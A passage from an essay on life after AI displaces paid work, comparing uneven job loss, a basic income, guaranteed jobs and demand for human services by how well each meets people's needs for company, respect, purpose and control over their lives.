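Science and medicine differ from chess because other people need the results. If a program could find a cure for a disease in a week, researchers who asked for ten years to find it themselves would be asking patients to die for the sake of their achievement. Danaher and Nyholm note that effort earns more praise only when it isn't arbitrary. Once the program existed, the extra years of work would be arbitrary, at least from a patient's point of view.

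Some of the value of science would survive if machines made the discoveries. On Hurka's account, knowledge is good for the person who has it, and the best knowledge explains many different facts by a few principles. A woman who came to understand why stars shine would still have that good. She might also understand a proof better for having worked it out herself, which would give her a reason to try before looking up the answer. As with a game of chess, nobody else would need the result, so it would do no harm if she took ten years.

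But she would not have discovered anything that nobody knew before, and many scientists care about that most. Even less of the value of medicine would remain. A doctor who loved the difficulty of diagnosis could work through old cases without looking at the answers. She would use the same skill and might take the same pride in being right, but no patient would get better because of her.

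## How different post-labour worlds would meet or miss these needs

A doctor who loses her job to a machine could end up in very different situations. She might be the only person on her street without a job. She might live on the same income as everybody else, or take a job the government created for her. Or patients might keep paying to see her because they want a human to look after them.

| World | Company | Respect | Purpose | Control over one's life |
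|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven job loss | Friends remain, but outings cost money | Low while neighbours expect people to have jobs | Hardest for people who built their lives around a career | Low, because money is short |
| Secure income for all | More free time, but fewer fixed occasions to meet | Depends on how far the norm to work fades | Up to each person | High, as long as the payments last |
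| Guaranteed jobs | Colleagues | Depends on whether others value the work | Strong if the work is useful | Depends on whether people can refuse |
| Paid human services | Plenty, though much of it with customers | High for people in demand | Strong, since customers want a person | Depends on pleasing customers |

These are judgements, and a real country would probably combine several of these worlds.

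### When only some people lose their jobs

Uneven job loss would probably be the worst of the four for the people it affected. It resembles present-day unemployment but could last longer. After a recession, people can often return to the kind of work they did before, but Chan and colleagues point out that AI could eliminate whole occupations permanently.

People who lose a job can also lose roles outside work. Stevenson writes that as the economy came to reward physical labour less, men who lost steady work often withdrew as partners, fathers, neighbours and volunteers.

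This stage could last a whole working life. Stevenson cites the "Engels pause" in Britain between 1760 and 1840, when output per head rose but real wages hardly did. A typical worker born as the new machines were spreading stopped working before workers gained much from them. AI may spread faster than steam power did, but other people's incomes will not rise quickly if its owners keep most of the early gains.

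### A secure income for all

An unconditional income would remove the poverty that makes unemployment so harmful. In *There is no post-work society, only a post-survival one*, the philosopher Manuel Delaflor proposes guaranteeing everyone essentials such as food, shelter, healthcare and energy. People would then work only for reasons such as ambition, meaning and status. That would suit those who could find such work, but there might be little of it if machines did nearly everything better.

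The payments would also have to grow. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a fixed sum would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy, and suggests tying payments to something like total output. If output per head doubled every five years, a fixed payment that began at 20 per cent of output per head would be worth only 5 per cent after ten years. Even if prices stayed the same, recipients would fall far behind the people who owned the machines.

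Money would do less to meet the need for respect. Chan and colleagues think a basic income would not restore people's standing where the norm to work is strong, though it might come closer where the norm is weak. If nearly everyone lived on a basic income, nobody would stand out for it.

American housewives went through something similar in the twentieth century, when washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food took over much of their work. According to Stevenson, people at first raised their standards, expecting whiter laundry and more elaborate meals. In 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. But less of this work was necessary, and many women felt it had no compelling purpose. The writer Betty Friedan called their unhappiness the "problem that has no name".

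Many of the unhappy housewives Betty Friedan described in *The Feminine Mystique* escaped their unhappiness by taking jobs, which most people in a post-labour world could not do. But Friedan also recommended education, civic life and creative work. The housewives usually got their money through a husband, and law and custom closed many other paths to them, disadvantages that a basic income would not impose. A woman with her own income and every other part of public life open to her might not need a job to find a purpose.

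People with more free time might also see more of one another, though it helps if they are free at the same time. Stevenson notes that shared weekends, evenings and school holidays mattered for well-being, as well as the number of free hours. Without jobs, people could meet whenever they liked but would have no set time to do so. Clubs, classes and religious services could give them regular times to meet.

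### Guaranteed jobs or cash

The case for offering people jobs as well as money is that work provides benefits that cash doesn't. In the refugee-camp experiment, work did much more good than the same amount of cash, and nobody in Marienthal turned down a guaranteed job. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that a basic income risks creating a "meaning vacuum". They would rather use the gains from AI to fund work that society needs but markets undervalue, such as mental health support, environmental restoration and education.

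In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) give an economic argument for governments to encourage people to work even when machines could replace them. The argument applies if work benefits others, for instance by making politics more stable, or if people underestimate how much good it does them. But they add that other ways of providing these benefits might be better in the long run. If people mainly need friends and a routine, a government might do more good by paying for sports clubs than by inventing jobs.

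Invented jobs could also demean the people who do them. If a government paid a man to carry stones across a yard one day and back the next, he would know that his employer thought he had nothing useful to offer. He might reasonably prefer to have the money and stay at home.

O'Neill and colleagues avoid this objection by choosing useful jobs, but this works only while the jobs stay useful. If machines became better than people at restoring wetlands, a job restoring wetlands would become make-work too. A job guarantee is therefore easiest to defend while machines don't do all the useful work, or for work that people want a human to do.

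The refugees believed their work was useful, so their gains are not evidence that make-work would help. Hussam and colleagues also warn that other kinds of job might not do as much good, since this one was part-time and sociable, and the employer put little stress on the workers.

A government could pay everyone an income and also offer jobs. People could then afford to turn down pointless jobs, and the government would struggle to fill them. But this safeguard would fail if people were still strongly expected to work, because some would take a pointless job to avoid admitting that they were out of work.

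### Paying for a human being

Governments might not have to create so many jobs if customers kept wanting people to serve them. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and handmade crafts. He counts nearly 50 million American jobs in sectors of this kind. He also cites Starbucks, which tried more automation and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

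Imas's forecast draws on the history of farming. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Machines made food cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent a growing share of their income on other things and workers moved into other industries. The economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attribute more than three-quarters of such shifts to people wanting different things as they get richer. If AI makes most products cheap, he expects people to spend more on the ones they want a human to provide.

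In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print just 21 per cent more. Imas thinks people see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce. The result suggests that human work could keep a premium, but that some of the premium comes from owning what others cannot have, so an economy that relied on it would always leave some people out.

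Imas limits his forecast to rich countries and accepts that workers' share of total income may fall. The economist Philip Trammell goes further, doubting that human services will keep a substantial share of spending in the long run. He points out that people are now hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, yet spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors kept creating new things to buy. Imas thinks craftspeople declined because most households were too poor to refuse cheap factory goods, and that demand for human work will grow once such goods cost very little. But AI could speed up the invention of new products, which makes Trammell's objection hard to dismiss.

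Where such jobs lasted, they would give people a real purpose, since a patient who wants a human nurse is better off with one, but they would not suit everyone. *What Will We Do?*, an essay by someone who runs a small educational institute, argues that caring for people takes a capacity for attention that many never develop, and that those who do it only because they have no alternative tend to burn out. Respect would also be uneven. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) expects charisma, appearance and face-to-face contact to matter more as AI takes over intellectual work. A shy man who is now respected as a good accountant might be respected much less as a waiter.

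### Belonging and conformity

In *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier agrees that relationships may be what people have left when machines do everything else, and this worries her. She thinks people can live meaningful lives without work, but not without a recognised place in society and the respect of their peers. A job lets people earn respect through what they do. She argues that when respect depends on belonging to a group, members police one another's behaviour and keep outsiders out.

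Her first example is the court of Louis XIV, where nobles gained land and lucrative posts through their connections. The memoirist duc de Saint-Simon spent years on disputes such as whether magistrates could wear a ceremonial hat in front of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there.

Collier finds a gentler version in Susan Ostrander's 1984 study of upper-class wives in a Midwestern city. None had grown up expecting to have a job. They sat on the boards of hospitals, operas and charities, and raised money from other rich people. Most enjoyed this, but about a third did not, and some doubted it achieved anything. One spoke of "that illusion of being useful", and another called much of it "busy work". Their lives were comfortable but narrow. They all belonged to the same exclusive clubs, and one woman still felt like an outsider twenty years after marrying into a leading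 family.

These women show that people may put up with make-work when it carries prestige, but no government could give everyone a position as prestigious as a seat on the opera's board.

In Boston's West End, where the sociologist Herbert Gans lived in 1957 and 1958, working-class Italian Americans had jobs but cared little about them. They spent their evenings with siblings, cousins and childhood friends. Their social life was warm, but children might bully a boy mercilessly for doing too well at school. One family that moved to a better-off town said their old friends had stopped visiting because "they think we're rich". When the city decided to demolish the neighbourhood, the residents failed to organise against it, partly because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead them.

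Collier acknowledges the limits of these cases. The courtiers had inherited centuries of feudal ceremony, the wives had husbands with jobs, and many people who disliked life in the West End had already left. All three groups also had something scarce to protect. Courtiers competed for the king's favour, the wives guarded their social position, and the West Enders were poor enough to need relatives they could rely on. Gans thought the West Enders put family before everyone else mostly as a sensible response to poverty, and that this habit was weakening as they became better off. The conformity may therefore have come more from competition or insecurity than from the lack of a career.

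A secure income could relieve some of that insecurity. Collier cites Adam Smith's view that commercial society made a better kind of friendship possible, because people who could support themselves no longer needed friends for protection or favours. An income that did not depend on a job might do the same. But Collier argues that people would still depend on their group for identity and belonging, and her cases are more persuasive here. A young man with a guaranteed income could afford to leave the West End, but he might still lose all his friends. He would be safer if he belonged to several groups, so that no single one could take away all his standing. A job now helps by giving him colleagues who don't know his family.

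### Cowen's surfeit of meaning

Cowen predicts that people will have too much meaning for a long time, while many others worry that AI will leave life empty. In a talk at Google DeepMind in July 2026, he said that powerful AI will force people to rebuild all their institutions, including companies, charities, universities and governments. He called this "the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken" and expects it to exhaust people. He thinks the rebuilding will take much longer than a year or two, though probably less than the forty years Americans needed to make the best use of electricity.

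Cowen thinks AI will eventually bring more leisure, but mostly late in life, after years of intense work. Keynes had imagined people spreading their leisure evenly across their working lives by working fifteen-hour weeks. Until the extra leisure comes, Cowen expects people to work harder, because those who learn to use AI early gain an advantage. He is 64 and says AI has made him much busier too.

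Cowen's forecast is about the transition, because he does not expect mass unemployment. He thinks many people will find jobs collecting data for AI, taking part in experiments or helping other countries adopt the technology. If machines did most of that work too, many of these jobs would disappear.

Cowen also assumes too quickly that living through dramatic events makes life meaningful. People find purpose in a great project mainly when they have a part in it. He expects the "AI maniacs", who throw themselves into the technology, to do well, and perhaps two-thirds of the well-educated professionals who succeed by following the rules to lose their positions within 20 to 25 years. A lawyer who lost her practice while others redesigned the courts would be living through momentous changes, but they might only make her feel useless.

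One of Cowen's examples, debate over who should have political authority, could outlast paid employment. He expects people to keep debating this even if AI could do it better, because they won't be willing to leave the question to machines. These debates could give citizens a real purpose, provided their decisions still counted.

### Growing up without expecting a job

Nearly all the evidence on life without work comes from people who once had a job or grew up expecting one. Children now learn to read, do sums and finish tasks they dislike partly because they will have to earn a living. If they no longer had to earn a living, parents and teachers would need to give them other reasons to do these things.

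*What Will We Do?* argues that free time alone will not turn people into artists, carers or thinkers, because they have to develop the necessary interests and habits when young. It cites research in which attitudes to reading formed by late adolescence explained a third of the variation in how much people read forty years later. Meanwhile, the share of 13-year-olds who read for fun almost every day fell from 27 per cent in 2012 to 14 per cent in 2023. The essay concludes that schools still train workers when they should prepare children for a life that may not include a job.

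The claim that this window "closes" is too strong. Two-thirds of the variation in adult reading remained unexplained, and a bookish home or temperament could account for much of the other third. The writer also runs an institute that offers the kind of education the essay recommends. But someone who reached 20 without ever enjoying anything difficult would plausibly find it harder to start.

The wives Ostrander studied are one of the few examples of people who grew up without expecting a job. Their families had prepared them for other duties, and most learned to raise money in the Junior League, a women's service organisation, before joining more important boards. One said, "If you're brought up this way, you just do it." Upbringing can evidently lead people into a demanding life without employment, but these women had roles waiting because there were so few of them. It would be cruel to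 train a whole generation for civic life if most of them then had nothing to do in it.

Societies have redesigned childhood before when they needed less labour. Stevenson describes how Americans in the early twentieth century sent more of their children to high school as farms needed fewer workers. High school gave young people a new stage of life and also led to better jobs. Schools in a post-labour world would have to persuade pupils to work hard without the prospect of a better job.

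### When nobody needs your labour

Workers can now pressure employers by striking, and governments need the taxes they pay. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, argues that governments would become much less responsive to citizens if they no longer needed citizens' labour. It compares such governments to "rentier states", which get most of their income from resources such as oil. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same comparison and suggests that every industry could become like oil extraction if owners of capital could produce wealth by renting AI workers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that these owners could turn their wealth into political power, and that other people's loss of influence might be permanent.

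*How to Count AIs* (2026) is less pessimistic, because people could still elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners offer some support for this view. Most no longer work, yet Cowen observes that voters love Britain's generous rule for raising state pensions, which he thinks is a terrible idea. But pensioners' governments still need millions of workers, and a government that needed nobody's labour might find it easier to ignore an election.

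Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but Norwegians had built strong democratic institutions long before they found oil. This suggests that people should secure their rights while they still have leverage. *Position* urges governments to pass taxes on AI in advance for a similar reason.

A basic income would not by itself give people bargaining power, since recipients would have no labour to withhold. A guaranteed job that nobody needed would not either, because a strike would disrupt nothing. Nurses and teachers would keep some bargaining power if people insisted on human ones. Korinek and Juelfs also mention spreading the ownership of capital widely. A person who owned shares in the machines would depend less on each year's government budget, though a hostile government could still seize those shares.

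### What people would gain

If we compare these worlds only by how well they replace jobs, we ignore the harm that poverty and bad jobs do now. Stevenson finds that equal percentage increases in income go with roughly equal gains in life satisfaction. If that pattern holds, raising one family's income from $10,000 to $20,000 would do about as much good as raising another's from $100,000 to $200,000, at a tenth of the cost. Wealth from AI could do a great deal of good if it reached the poor.

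A basic income might not reach the people who lose their jobs, especially those in other countries. Imas worries about developing countries that have built their economies on making standard goods for rich ones. A garment worker in Bangladesh could lose her job to a machine in Ohio and receive nothing from an American basic income.

Machines could also spare people dangerous and tedious work, which *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’* calls plainly beneficial. The paper argues that people could in principle get the benefits of work elsewhere, except for contributing to society. It ties that contribution to work in a broad sense, which includes more than paid jobs.

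Many jobs provide these benefits badly. Collier describes the Chicago workers whom the broadcaster Studs Terkel interviewed in the early 1970s. Labourers and advertising executives complained that others treated them like robots, and the unhappiest felt they had no chance to use their talents. But unglamorous jobs can be good. About 85 per cent of Americans tell the pollster Pew that they are at least somewhat satisfied with their jobs. When offices and casinos reopened after the Covid lockdowns, many people with ordinary jobs were relieved to go back. One woman cried for joy when she returned to work at a visitor centre, where she loved helping people.

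AI will not necessarily take the worst jobs first. O'Neill and colleagues compared how exposed 417 occupations were to automation with how satisfying and meaningful people found them. On estimates from 2013, the most exposed jobs tended to be the least satisfying. On estimates from 2023, that pattern weakened or even reversed, with teachers and therapists among the more exposed. Exposure measures what AI might be able to do, not which jobs will disappear, and better robots could change the pattern again. But for some years, machines might take over work that people love while people still do unpleasant jobs such as cleaning toilets.

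If the gains did reach people in poverty or dangerous jobs, they should count for a great deal. Food, shelter and a healthy body are vital needs in Wiggins's sense, because hardly anything can substitute for them. Little could make up for a miner's damaged lungs, for example. People can often replace the company and purpose they find in a job, though doing so may be hard. An accountant who is made redundant might find much of what she misses about the office in a choir.
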